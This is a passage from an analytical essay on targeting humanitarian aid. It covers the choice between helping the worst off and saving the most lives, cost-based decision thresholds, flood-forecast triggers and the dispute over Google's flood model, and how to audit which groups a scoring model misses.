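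People in the greatest danger have the strongest claim to help, which favours the camp. But choosing it over the town means 18 more deaths, which makes sense only if preventing a death in the camp counts at least four times as much as preventing one in the town. Choosing the town saves the most lives. Always choosing this way, though, would leave the people who are most expensive to reach without aid, and an army could divert aid from a camp by blocking the roads and raising the cost. Reaching the largest number of people is easy to report to donors, and it favours those who are cheap to help.

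A target can commit an agency to one of these principles without anyone having chosen it. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, explain this with a standard family of poverty measures:

P = (1/n) Σ ((z − y)/z)^α

Here z is the poverty line, y is a household's income, n is the number of households, and the sum covers only those below the line. Suppose the line is $100 a month, one household has $95 and another has $50, and the agency has $5 to give. With α = 0, the measure counts poor households, so the $5 should go to the first household, which then reaches the line and is no longer counted. With α = 1, the measure falls by the same amount whichever household gets the money. With α = 2, it falls 19 times as much if the poorer household gets the money. An agency that promises to "lift as many people as possible out of poverty" is therefore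 committed to helping those nearest the line first.

Official categories depend on similar choices. FAO and WFP rate a country as a hunger hotspot of "very high concern" if more than 500,000 people, or more than 10 percent of the population analysed, are in Phase 4 and the number is likely to rise. A country of 40 million with 520,000 people in Phase 4 meets the first threshold, and a country of 2 million with 210,000 meets the second. A country of 4.5 million with 440,000 meets neither. Someone had to choose both thresholds and decide that meeting either one was enough.

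### How the UN narrowed its appeals

In June 2025, OCHA responded to funding cuts by identifying a "hyper-prioritised" core of that year's appeal, which sought $29 billion for 114 million people. The full plans had sought $44 billion for about 180 million. Country teams started with areas at the two highest levels of a five-level severity scale, then selected the most urgent life-saving work there. The 2026 appeal had a core from the start, covering 87 million of the 135 million people targeted. For 2027, OCHA's analysis shows a larger share of the response going to people with the most severe needs, according to a UN News story carried by allAfrica (2026).

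This puts the worst off ahead of the largest number, and the 2026 figures give a rough idea of the price. The core plan cost $23 billion, or $264 per person. The rest of the appeal cost $10 billion for 48 million people, or $208 per person. At the lower cost, $23 billion would have covered about 110 million people instead of 87 million. (These averages mix countries with very different costs, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.)

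One objection to a strict severity rule is that severity changes. A family in Phase 3 that loses its food aid may sell its animals and be in Phase 4 by the next assessment. FAO and WFP argue that early intervention protects livelihoods at a much lower cost than a late response. This is a reason to help some people before they qualify as the worst off, which the rule almost never allows.

The ranking also depends on surveys, which the funding cuts have reduced too. FAO and WFP estimate that aid to food sectors in crises fell by 59 percent between 2022 and 2025. Choosing by area also misses people in severe need who live in areas where the average need is milder.

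Aid groups such as Concern Worldwide object that if the UN draws its boundaries to fit the money it expects, the appeal no longer shows donors how much need they are leaving unmet. The 2026 appeal partly answers this by publishing the full count, the target and the core separately. The defence of narrowing is that the money was going to run out anyway, and an open order of priority is better than letting the outcome depend on which donors happened to pay. That seems right to me, but it doesn't justify this particular order.

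### When to act on a probability

Once an agency has decided whom it wants to help, it still has to decide how sure it must be before acting. Let p be the probability that a household or district is in need. A false alarm, meaning aid sent where there was no need, costs F. A miss, meaning no aid where there was need, costs M. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and waiting has an expected cost of pM, so acting is better when:

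(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F/(F + M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the cutoff probability is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. At a probability of 20 percent, the expected harm is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from acting and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from waiting, so the agency should act even though the alarm will probably be false.

The loss from a miss (M) should include only the harm that aid would have prevented, minus the cost of the aid. If aid costs 1 and prevents harm worth 10, the loss from a false alarm (F) is 1, M is 9 and the cutoff is 0.1. If the same aid arrives late and prevents only half the harm, M falls to 4 and the cutoff doubles to 0.2. Cash can justify a lower cutoff because it is still useful to a poor family that turns out not to be in crisis. If it is worth 60 percent of its cost to them, F falls to 0.4 and, with M at 9, the cutoff falls to about 0.04.

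The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, and maximizing a standard test score does not give the same cutoff. F1, for example, weights a miss and a false alarm equally. For a calibrated model, the cutoff that gives the best F1 is half of that F1, so a model whose best F1 is 0.8 reaches it at a cutoff of 0.4. An agency that uses this cutoff treats a miss as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Where Machefer and colleagues report F1 at the best cutoff, they chose that cutoff for each country from the test data, which a forecaster could not have done in advance.

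### What a fixed budget does to the cutoff

Suppose 400 of 1,000 households have a probability of need above 0.1, but there is money for only 150. The agency has to rank the households by probability and stop when the money runs out. If the 150th household has a probability of 0.4, the cutoff rises to 0.4, regardless of how harmful anyone thinks each type of error is.

A cutoff t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. At a cutoff of 0.4, the ratio is 1.5. If further cuts push the cutoff up to 0.6, the ratio falls to 0.67, which implies that helping someone who did not need it is worse than failing to help someone who did. Few aid workers would defend that ratio. It arises because giving a place to one household now means denying it to another.

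The gap between the two cutoffs shows what more money would achieve. If aid costs 1 and prevents harm worth 10, and the next household in line has a probability of about 0.4 of needing it, aiding that household would prevent harm worth about 4 on average. An agency can show donors this figure, which is more informative than an error rate.

With a fixed budget and equal stakes, the agency only needs probabilities that put households in the right order. When stakes differ, it should rank households by expected harm prevented per dollar. If aid costs the same and would prevent either loss, a household with a 30 percent chance of a loss of 20 comes before one with a 50 percent chance of a loss of 10.

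### When the probability is only a range

Sources may disagree so much that the agency can say only that the probability of need lies between 0.05 and 0.25. The cutoff of 0.1 falls inside that range, so the rule gives no answer. The regret rule, which minimises the largest loss compared with the best choice, does:

| | Expected cost if p = 0.05 | Expected cost if p = 0.25 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
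| Act | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.45 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

If the true probability is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 higher from acting than from waiting. If it is 0.25, the expected loss is 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5 higher from waiting. The agency should therefore act, because acting wrongly would add less to the expected loss than waiting wrongly.

With only two options and losses like these, the regret rule amounts to comparing the middle of the range, here 0.15, with the cutoff. The agency would act as long as a miss is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, so people who disagree about whether the ratio is 7 or 20 can still agree on what to do. If there is time, checking the case in person first may be better than either option.

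### Setting a trigger for anticipatory action

Anticipatory action applies the same reasoning to a forecast. Agencies and donors agree on the trigger, the follow-up actions and the funding before the season starts, so they don't have to argue about an uncertain forecast while the river is rising. Machefer and colleagues put funding for such plans at only 1 percent of international humanitarian assistance in 2025.

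To choose a trigger, a team runs the forecast model on past years and counts the errors. In this invented example, a river flooded badly in 8 of 40 years, a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, and each activation costs $5 million:

| Act when the forecast probability exceeds | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms | Total cost of errors | Average spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
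| 50% | 5 | 3 | 3 | 30 | $1.0 million |
| 30% | 7 | 1 | 7 | 16 | $1.8 million |
| 10% | 8 | 0 | 13 | 13 | $2.6 million |

The 10 percent trigger has the lowest cost of errors, as the formula predicts, but a fund with $2 million a year cannot afford it. The test is also less conclusive than it looks, because catching 7 of 8 past floods is compatible with a long-run detection rate anywhere from 47 to nearly 100 percent, and a team that tries dozens of triggers will find one that fits the past by luck. Triggers for rarer floods are even harder to test. Zambia's protocol uses a flood expected once in 20 years (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026, *When are AI models ready for deployment?*), and a 40-year record would contain about two.

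The CERF plan for Bangladesh in 2020 had two stages. Agencies would get ready if a global forecast gave more than a 50 percent chance of a one-in-five-year flood on the Jamuna River. CERF would release money if the national forecasting centre then predicted, five days ahead, that the water would pass a set level. Both conditions were met that July, and CERF released $5.2 million. WFP sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households, and a later survey found that recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating than similar households that had not been paid. If the flood had not come, the cash would still have reached poor families, so a false alarm would have cost much less than the sum released.

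A trigger can miss a disaster when its model relies on a wrong assumption, as happened in Malawi. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that insures governments against drought, sold Malawi a policy for the 2015–16 season for almost $5 million. When a severe drought struck, the agency's model estimated that about 21,000 people were affected, too few for a payout, while the official count of people needing food was around 6.5 million. The model had assumed a slower-growing type of maize than most farmers had planted. After correcting this, the agency paid $8.1 million in January 2017, nine months after Malawi declared a disaster. A plan should therefore state who can override the trigger when evidence on the ground contradicts the model.

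Full accounts of the harm caused by a false alarm are harder to find. Money is spent unnecessarily, and people who left their homes for nothing may ignore the next warning.

### The dispute over Google's flood model

Google runs an AI flood-forecasting system that covers more than 80 countries, including many where rivers have no gauges. In 2024 its researchers reported that the model's forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from GloFAS, the main public global system. Li and colleagues reanalysed the published results for 5,065 gauged river basins and concluded that the evidence did not support using the model for real warnings.

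The argument is mostly about what counts as a correct warning. Google's researchers defined a ten-year flood separately for the model and the river. The model scored a hit if its simulated flow passed the model's own ten-year level within two days of the real flow passing the real one. Li and colleagues instead required the simulated flow to pass the level observed in the river, on the same day. The results for same-day estimates, pooled over all basins, were:

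| Flood size | Definition | Floods missed | Warnings that were false | How costly a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify acting on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | Google's | 66% | 68% | 2.1 times |
| 10-year | Li and colleagues' | 94% | 93% | 13 times |
| 50-year | Google's | 79% | 79% | 3.8 times |
| 50-year | Li and colleagues' | 95% | 98% | 49 times |
| 100-year | Google's | 86% | 83% | 4.9 times |
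| 100-year | Li and colleagues' | 94% | 99% | 99 times |

The last column follows from the cutoff formula. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an agency should act on all three kinds of warning under Google's definition and on none of them under the critics' definition.

Google has a good reason to use separate levels for modelled and real flows. Suppose the real ten-year level is 1,000 cubic metres per second and a model always simulates 20 percent too little water, so its own ten-year level is 800. A real flow of 1,050 appears in the model as 840. A warning system that compared this with the real level would miss the flood, but one that uses the model's level gives the right alert. Flood services commonly work this way, and a river without a gauge has no observed level to use. Li and colleagues accept that the method has legitimate uses, but they argue that it hides errors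 in the size of a flood, which matter for evacuations, and that a model should perform well against real measurements before anyone trusts it on rivers without them.

The two-day window is harder to defend for every use, because an error of two days may matter little for a cash payment but can make an evacuation useless. Agencies should therefore test the model against the timing their own action requires. Even under Google's definition, the model missed two thirds of ten-year floods, and forecasts further ahead will tend to be worse. A trigger that relies on the model alone would leave many communities without help.

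Both sides' results show that Google's model outperforms GloFAS. Li and colleagues object that GloFAS is a weak benchmark, because many flood services use models tuned to their own rivers. *Keeping humans in the loop improves flood forecasting* (Owen, 2026) describes a study in which a US regional forecasting centre's system generally predicted flood peaks better than machine-learning models, especially when forecasting further ahead. This is a reason to prefer a good local service where one exists, but many of the countries Google covers don't have one.

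Google's researchers published a reply to the critique in 2026. Machefer and colleagues cite both and treat the debate as a warning about what can happen when early-warning systems lack continuous oversight and expert input.

Google has since improved the model, which now uses an AI weather forecast and training data from nearly 16,000 gauges, up from 5,680, according to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026) reports that the new version, whose code is open, extends reliable forecasts by six days on rivers with gauges and by one day on rivers without them. But the paper measures how well the model tracks daily river flow. Public reviewers pointed out that it reports no rates of missed floods or false alarms, and that the new weather input may make the model underestimate peaks. An agency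 still cannot use these results to set a cost-based trigger.

### Weighting errors by how poor people are

So far every miss has counted equally, as in an ordinary accuracy score. Dietrich and colleagues weight each household by (z/y)^ρ, where z is the poverty line and y is the household's income or consumption. As in the Togo study, a higher ρ gives poorer people more weight. With ρ = 2, a dollar given to a household at half the poverty line counts four times as much as a dollar given to one at the line. Giving aid to a household at 1.5 times the line instead of one at half the line then loses 3.56 units of welfare per dollar, while giving it to a household 5 percent above the line instead of one 5 percent below loses 0.2.

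The weights can change which model looks best. Dietrich and colleagues trained a linear model and boosted trees on a survey of 11,280 households in Malawi, then simulated dividing a fixed budget equally among everyone each model classed as poor. The trees classified 81 percent of households correctly, compared with 80 percent for the linear model, but using them led to a greater loss of welfare. This is partly because the number of people a model selects determines how much each of them receives. When each selected household received a set amount regardless of the budget, the trees did better.

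Weighting does not correct bad data. In Tanzania, the researchers trained one model on spending that families recalled in interviews and another on spending they recorded in diaries. When applied to the same households, the first model classed 53 percent as poor and the second classed 39 percent as poor. Across the two countries, the researchers attribute up to half of the welfare lost through targeting errors to such data problems.

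Someone also has to choose ρ. With ρ = 0, it makes no difference who gets the money. Researchers estimate ρ from tax systems or from experiments in which people divide money, but neither method shows what value an aid programme ought to use. The people affected rarely get to see the choice. Dietrich and colleagues found ten public cash programmes in East Africa that used proxy means tests. Only five gave any information about their method, and only one published its full formula. Officials have a reason to keep the formula secret, since families could hide assets that count against them, but knowing ρ, or knowing that a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, would not help a family cheat.

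### Learning the weights from people's choices

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, proposes learning such weights from the public. A survey called Allot, available in six languages, presents each participant with 27 dilemmas about who should receive scarce aid. The AllotNet model assumes that people score each option on seven criteria and multiply each score by a weight. If option A's total is U(A) and option B's is U(B), the chance that a person chooses A is:

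1/(1 + exp(U(B) − U(A)))

The chance is 50 percent if the totals are equal and 73 percent if A's is one point higher. The model learns eight sets of weights and blends them according to a participant's background. This is meant to preserve disagreements between cultures, because a single average could produce a rule that nobody holds.

AllotNet has not yet been trained on responses from real people. Nowak created an artificial population with known weights, generated 104 million responses from it, and checked whether the model could recover the weights. The model passed all 16 checks set in advance, although Nowak says that two are weaker than their titles suggest. This is a sensible way to test the software, but it cannot show how people would choose. The only human responses are 206 from 12 people in internal testing, which Nowak excluded from training. The real study will be far smaller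 than the artificial one, so Nowak plans to compare AllotNet with a simpler statistical model that may suit the smaller study better.

Even with real data, the survey would show participants' preferences, which may not be fair. Nowak notes that people tend to favour their own group, and a model that learns from their choices could learn the same bias. If cultures disagree, Nowak leaves it to the person in charge to decide whose weights apply in a particular camp. The seven criteria are secret until August 2030 to avoid influencing participants, so outsiders cannot yet debate whether they are the right ones.

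Nowak's main safeguard is that the system can put people in a queue for human review but can never reject anyone. This protects people less than it seems to when the budget is fixed. If 1,000 families are in the queue and there is money for 300, the last 700 will get nothing, even though the software rejected none of them.

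## Choosing which cases to verify in person

An agency that puts 1,000 families in a queue for human review may have staff to visit only 200. It has to work out which visits are most likely to change a decision. Visiting the families its model rates as most at risk rarely does, because most of them need aid and would get it anyway.

Screening, which means checking a case's actual need before allocating aid, is labour-intensive. In Dibao, China's minimum-income programme, township staff check records, visit homes, interview neighbours and organise community appraisals, according to *Who Is Prioritized?* (2026). County officials then decide, and the authorities recheck recipients periodically.

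### Why a perfect score still misallocates aid

Suppose 100 households have identical records and 70 of them are in need. A perfect model gives each household a risk of 0.7. An agency with 50 places will on average give 35 to households in need and 15 to households that are not. More data of the same kind cannot reduce this aleatoric uncertainty.

How much aid goes to the wrong households depends on how risk is distributed among them. A good model makes few mistakes if nearly every household has a risk close to 0 or 1, but choosing by score is no better than a lottery if every household has a risk of 0.5.

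### Checking the middle of the list

Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, worked out which households to visit when a programme can visit a share s of the population and give aid to a share b. The agency gives aid without a visit to everyone whose risk is above an upper line U. It visits everyone between a lower line L and U, and helps those it finds in need. Everyone below L gets nothing. If F(r) is the share of the population with a risk of r or lower, the two budgets determine the lines:

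- Visits: F(U) − F(L) = s
- Aid: 1 − F(U) + ∫ r dF(r) = b, with the integral running from L to U

In the aid equation, 1 − F(U) is the share served directly, and the integral is the expected share found to be in need through visits.

An example shows the reason for this order. Suppose an agency serves a household with a risk of 0.6 directly and visits one with a risk of 0.9. On average it helps 1.5 households in need and uses 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 places, because the visited household takes a place only if it is in need. If the agency instead visits the 0.6 household and serves the other directly, it still helps 1.5 households in need but uses only 1.6 places. Households with the highest risks should therefore get aid without a visit. Visiting those with the lowest risks is a poor use of staff, since these visits seldom find anyone in need, so the visits should go to households with risks directly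 below U.

Suppose an agency can aid 30 percent of 10,000 households and visit 20 percent, and the households' risk of being in need is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without visits, the agency serves every household with a risk above 0.70. Their average risk is 0.85, so 85 percent of the aid, or 2,550 of 3,000 places, reaches households in need.

With visits, the equations become U − L = 0.2 and 1 − U + 0.2(U − 0.1) = 0.3, which give U = 0.85 and L = 0.65:

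| Risk | Households | What the agency does | Households aided | Of these, in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | 1,500 | Gives aid directly | 1,500 | 1,387.5 |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 2,000 | Visits, then aids those in need | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Below 0.65 | 6,500 | Gives nothing | 0 | 0 |

About 96 percent of the aid now reaches households in need. Exclusion error falls much less, from 49 to 42 percent, because there are only 3,000 places for the 5,000 households in need. Even with perfect knowledge, 40 percent of these households would be left out.

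The ordinary cutoff of 0.70 is always inside the band, but rarely in the middle. Each further visit achieves less. The first visit, to a household at 0.70, has a 30 percent chance of freeing a place, and that place has a 70 percent chance of going to a household in need. The visit therefore gets aid to an average of 0.21 more households in need. By the 2,000th visit, the gain has fallen to 0.12.

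There is usually no simple formula for other distributions of risk. The researchers' published code starts with an assumed average risk in the band, calculates how many places the visits would free, moves the band accordingly, and repeats these steps until the result stops changing.

### Tests on demining and income data

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested the method on artificial populations and two real datasets. In each test the agency could visit as many cases as it could serve.

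| Population | Share served, and share visited | Aid reaching cases in need, no visits | With visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, risk mostly near 0 or 1 | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Artificial, risk spread evenly | 35% | 82% | 99% |
| Artificial, risk clustered around 0.5 | 35% | 62% | 85% |
| Artificial, risk always 0.5 | 35% | 50% | 75% |
| Landmines in Granada, Colombia | 10% | 37% | 70% |
| Incomes in the United States | 30% | 65% | 80% |

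In the artificial populations, the gain grows with aleatoric uncertainty. The demining test divided the municipality of Granada into 773 squares, each 500 metres wide, about a tenth of them contaminated. The model had learned from 14 other municipalities, so this was a fair test of a new place. Because the number of squares served matched the number contaminated, the share of contaminated squares missed fell from 63 to 30 percent. (The main text of the study puts the figure without visits at 39 percent instead of 37.)

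The choice of squares to visit mattered a great deal. Visiting squares at random raised a simpler model's result only from 35 to 39 percent. With the better model, checking the squares just below the ordinary cutoff, as many managers would do by instinct, reached 57 percent, and centring the band on the cutoff reached 63 percent. However, these results rest on fewer than 80 contaminated squares in one municipality and on records that reveal the truth at no cost.

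The income test shows that the arithmetic works on 1.6 million real records, but it provides little evidence that the method can find poor households. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues describe the test as finding low-income people for social programmes, but the recorded outcome is whether someone earned more than $50,000, which 37 percent did. If the target had been the other 63 percent, a lottery would have been right 63 percent of the time, and the model's 65 percent would have been barely better. The scores make more sense if the target was the higher earners.

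### Splitting the money between visits and aid

So far the budgets for visits and aid have been fixed separately. If they come from the same fund, the agency can compare costs household by household. Suppose aid costs $100 and a visit costs $15. Serving a household with risk r directly costs $100. Visiting it first costs 15 + 100r on average, because the agency pays for aid only if the household is in need. The visit is cheaper when r is below 0.85, and in general when:

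r < 1 − (cost of a visit)/(cost of aid)

The upper line therefore depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The total budget and the spread of risk determine how far down the list the visits go.

At these prices, the programme in the example costs $330,000. If the agency spent all of it on aid and made no visits, it would serve 3,300 households, about 2,755 of them in need, compared with 2,887 in need under the two-stage method. If a visit cost $33 or more, the agency should make none, because $330,000 is enough to serve every household scoring above 0.67 directly, and checking those households would cost more than it saved.

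The rule assigns no value to aid given to a household that is not in need. If cash still does such a household some good, a visit saves less and the agency should make fewer visits.

### When the assumptions fail

The method assumes that visitors always judge need correctly. Suppose instead that they recognise 90 percent of households in need and wrongly approve 10 percent of the rest, and that the agency gives any spare places to the next households on the list. About 93 percent of the aid in the example reaches households in need, still well above 85 percent. If visitors are right only 60 percent of the time, the programme does slightly worse than with no visits. Even when they are right 90 percent of the time, about 116 households in need with scores between 0.70 and 0.85 lose aid that the ordinary cutoff would have given them, so these households need a way to contest the visitor's finding.

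Need is hard to measure even during a visit. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* notes that survey measures of income depend on how the survey is designed, and that a household can be poor in one season and not in another. A short visit that records only roofing and furniture may add little to a model that already uses that information.

An earlier method by Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, assumes only that a check improves the estimate. In their example, a lender has $2,000, a loan costs $400 and a check costs $50. Five applicants have good records, and a loan to each is worth $750. Eight have no credit history, and a loan to any of them is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or nothing. Lending to the five is worth $3,750. Checking the eight and lending to the expected four who pass costs the same but is worth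 $4,000, so this group is worth checking even though it looks worse on average. A lender can find out how much checks reveal by trying them on a small random sample first.

Visits also require access, which staff often lack behind a front line. A rule of "no visit, no aid" would then deny households aid because staff couldn't reach them. Deciding by risk score alone is better for these households, but their efficient cutoff is higher than the ordinary one. With visits going on elsewhere, an extra place in the example reaches 0.81 households in need on average, so giving a place to a household that nobody can visit is efficient only if its risk is above 0.81. A besieged family with a risk of 0.75 would lose the aid it would have received under the old cutoff of 0.70. An agency that finds this unacceptable can reserve places for areas its staff cannot enter.

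Need can also change between the visit and the delivery of aid. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) found that a proxy means test in Burkina Faso at first identified poor households 14 percent more accurately than community ranking, but that community ranking was more accurate after one year. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) explains that this was partly because communities gave weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) studied four African countries over ten years and found that errors averaged 42.4 percent with up-to-date data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Changes in households' circumstances caused about three times as much of this rise as changes in the link between those circumstances and poverty. Retraining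 the model on a new sample therefore fixes only the smaller part of the problem, and the agency also has to collect new information on the households. The study recommends doing both every one to three years. Phone data also become outdated. *Model Decay CDR Wealth Prediction in Haiti* found that a model was 15 to 30 percent less predictive than one trained two years later. These figures come from ordinary poverty programmes, and need after a flood or an attack can change within days.

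### Random checks of low scores

The most serious failure is a score that is biased against a group, because the method may never select the households whose visits would reveal the bias. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 households are displaced and have the same spread of true risk as everyone else, but their scores are all 0.1 too low. Visits can correct some of the resulting errors. For example, a displaced household with a true risk of 0.78 scores 0.68, so it would miss the ordinary cutoff but now gets a visit.

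If the model scores displaced households 0.3 too low, one with a true risk of 0.9 scores 0.6 and isn't visited. Only those with a true risk above 0.95 score high enough for a visit. Of the 500 displaced households in need, about 49 get aid, an exclusion error of 90 percent, compared with 42 percent for everyone else. Every visit the agency makes could still suggest that the model is working well, because the agency doesn't visit the households that the low scores exclude.

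Retraining doesn't solve this, as Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) showed in simulations of lending in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*. In one simulation, the first training set included nobody from a minority group who had repaid a loan. The lender retrained its model in each of 12 rounds but approved nobody from that group, because people it refused never got the chance to show that they would repay. A model that started with representative data approved 59 percent of the group. The biased model's AUC was 0.80 on the data the lender had collected, but its true AUC was 0.67. Approving 1 percent of refused applicants at random raised the group's approval rate to 15 percent, still far below 59 percent.

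An agency can sample refused cases at random more safely than a lender can. A loan approved at random may ruin someone who can't repay it, whereas a random visit costs the agency a few dollars and intrudes on the family. The agency should deliberately spread its visits across groups. If a group makes up 1 percent of refused cases and the agency checks 1 percent of refusals at random, it has to refuse 10,000 cases before it can expect to check one from that group.

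In the example, the agency could take 200 visits from the band and use them to check households below the lower line, choosing 100 displaced households and 100 others at random. The model predicts that about 22 of the displaced households are in need, but the agency finds about 48, a gap too large to be due to chance. For the other households, both numbers are about 32. Moving the visits means the agency reaches about 25 fewer households in need in the band, but aid to those found by the random checks makes up part of that loss.

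Because the agency knows each household's chance of a random visit, it can also estimate how many people in need the programme misses. If it visited 100 of the 950 low-scoring displaced households, each household it found in need would represent 9.5 households, giving an estimated total of about 450 in need. Tax authorities similarly want to audit the returns most likely to involve unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) tested a single selection method for both purposes on US audit data. The method recovered about as much money as methods designed only to maximize revenue and gave unbiased estimates, though its results varied more. A few random visits to households above the upper line are also worthwhile, because those with inflated scores would otherwise receive aid without any check.

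### Visits, a better model or more aid

The money for visits could instead pay for a better model or more aid. In the example, the score was already perfect, so trying to improve it with the same data would have achieved nothing, and spending $30,000 on visits did more good than spending it on aid. Real scores are far from perfect, which makes the comparison harder.

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compared a slightly better model with slightly more places. In the simplest version, where benefits follow a normal curve, the gain from more places divided by the gain from better prediction is:

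√(share of variation the model explains) / (share of people served)

If the model explains 16 percent of the variation in how much people would benefit and the programme serves 5 percent of them, a small increase in places does about eight times as much good as a comparable improvement in the model (√0.16/0.05 = 8). But improving the model can still do more good per dollar. In a population of one million, serving another 1 percent at $100 per person costs $1 million. If the comparable model improvement costs $50,000, it achieves an eighth as much for a twentieth of the money. The eightfold estimate assumes that the aid helps nearly everyone who gets it.

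In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compared two ways for a programme to reach more of the worst-off people: improving its predictions and adding places. They found that improving predictions helps more mainly when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Their German model explained 15 percent of the variation in how long jobseekers stayed unemployed. With places for 25 percent of jobseekers, selecting people with the model reached 56 percent of those who would be out of work for over a year. Reaching 75 percent of that group required places for about 40 percent of jobseekers. Replacing the model with a decision tree of at most four questions, which fits on one sheet of paper, reduced the number reached by only 1 to 8 percent. The study assumes no harm from serving someone who isn't in need,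 which favours adding places over both better prediction and visits.

The right split between surveys and transfers can also depend on the agency's goal. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* simulated cash transfers with data on 4,694 Ethiopian households, at a cost of $13 per household surveyed and $100 per household paid. A programme with survey data on 20 percent of households and money to pay 5 percent had about the right balance for reaching as many poor households as possible. If the goal gave more weight to the very poorest, the same programme should have spent more on surveys and less on transfers.

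Agencies also have a cheaper option, making better use of the existing scores. Simulations in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, based on surveys from nine African countries, measured each approach by its share of the improvement that perfect knowledge of household consumption would bring. When the agency treated predictions as exact, a linear model achieved 14.6 percent and a machine learning model achieved 20.7 percent. The linear model achieved 24.5 percent when the agency allowed for the error in each prediction. Households with extremely low predictions then got smaller payments, because some of those predictions were low only by chance, and the same budget reached about 1.8 times as many poor people.

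## Testing who bears the errors before and after launch

Random visits can show how many people in need a programme misses. An agency also has to know which groups those people belong to, because a programme with a tolerable average error can still miss almost everyone in need in one group.

### Auditing a model by group

An audit starts with a list of groups, and drawing it up takes local knowledge. Displacement may matter most in one district, language or clan in another, and farming or herding in a third. Groups also overlap, so widows in displaced families may do much worse than widows or displaced families in general. The agency should settle the list before it sees any results. If it tests 20 groups that the programme treats no differently from others, about one will show a statistically significant gap by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

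The agency then needs a sample drawn independently of the model's data, because a test on registered households misses families who never registered. Interviewers can list every dwelling in randomly chosen places, including informal settlements, and visit a random selection of those dwellings. At each one they measure need directly and record whether the household was in the model's data and whether the programme selected it.

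Suppose the results for one area are as follows:

| | Residents | Displaced people |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 240 | 60 |
| In need and in the model's data | 216 | 24 |
| In need and selected | 168 | 18 |
| Share reached, among everyone in need | 70% | 30% |
| Share reached, among those in the data | 78% | 75% |

The programme reaches 186 of the 300 people in need, or 62 percent, but this overall rate does not show the gap between the groups. Displaced people make up a fifth of those in need but 37 percent of those the programme misses. An audit limited to people in the data would find almost no gap.

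An audit of a large population has to estimate these rates from a sample. If the sample includes 50 displaced people in need and the programme reaches 30 percent of them, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 13 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 17 and 43 percent, clearly below 70. If one person in five is in need, finding those 50 takes about 250 interviews, and the margin widens if they all come from a few villages. Smaller gaps require larger samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 60 percent, the agency would need about 350 people in need from each group. An audit with only 50 per group could easily miss such a difference, so finding no significant gap would not show that the groups fare equally.

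### Why a programme misses one group

In the example, 36 of the 42 displaced people whom the programme missed had no record in the data. Retraining the model would not help these 36, who need another way to enter the programme, such as registering in person. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) uses phone and satellite data to map poverty in Sri Lanka. It warns that phone records can under-represent people who share a phone or have none, and that averaging their neighbours' records does not correct this.

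A group can also have too few training cases. If only 100 of 5,000 surveyed households are displaced, a model that minimises total error will mostly fit the patterns of poverty among residents. A solid roof may indicate comfort for a resident family, but a displaced family with the same kind of roof may be spending most of its income on rent. The team can retrain the model with 25, 50 and 100 displaced households and test each version on the same held-out families. If the error is still falling at 100, interviewing more displaced households would probably help.

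More interviews won't help if the label measures need differently in the two groups. Suppose two families each spend $90 per person a month, but one owns its home and the other pays $40 of that in rent. A label based on spending treats them as equally poor, although the second has much less left for food. The team can detect this only by comparing the label with another measure of need, such as what families eat.

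The choice of label can change which areas count as poor. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues measured poverty with an index of assets and housing from the 2012 census. Only 17 of the 25 poorest administrative divisions by this index were also among the 25 poorest by consumption. All 1,925 smaller areas they labelled as poor for training were rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from.

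A shared cutoff can exclude a group even when its scores are calibrated. Suppose 30 percent of residents and 30 percent of displaced people are in need. With good data on residents, the model gives 30 percent of them a score of 0.8 and the rest a score of about 0.09. It can't tell displaced people apart, so it gives them all 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the programme reaches 80 percent of the residents in need and none of the displaced people in need. The agency could collect better data on displaced people, visit them, or set a separate cutoff for them.

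If the agency can fix the cause of the unequal errors, it should change the model and repeat the audit with new households. Otherwise it can limit the model to places and groups where it works, or use it only to add people to a list drawn up another way. It should drop the model if a practical alternative would reach more of the worst-served group without large losses elsewhere. It has to audit the alternative too, because simpler rules can treat groups less equally. In Togo, choosing recipients by area produced larger gaps between groups than choosing them by phone records.

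### When equal scores lead to unequal errors

Many people would want a fair programme to treat everyone with the same score alike and to miss the same share of people in need in every group. These two aims can conflict even when the scores are right.

Suppose a camp and a town have 1,000 people each, and the programme has 600 places. In both the camp and the town, 80 percent of the people who score 0.8 are in need, as are 20 percent of those who score 0.2.

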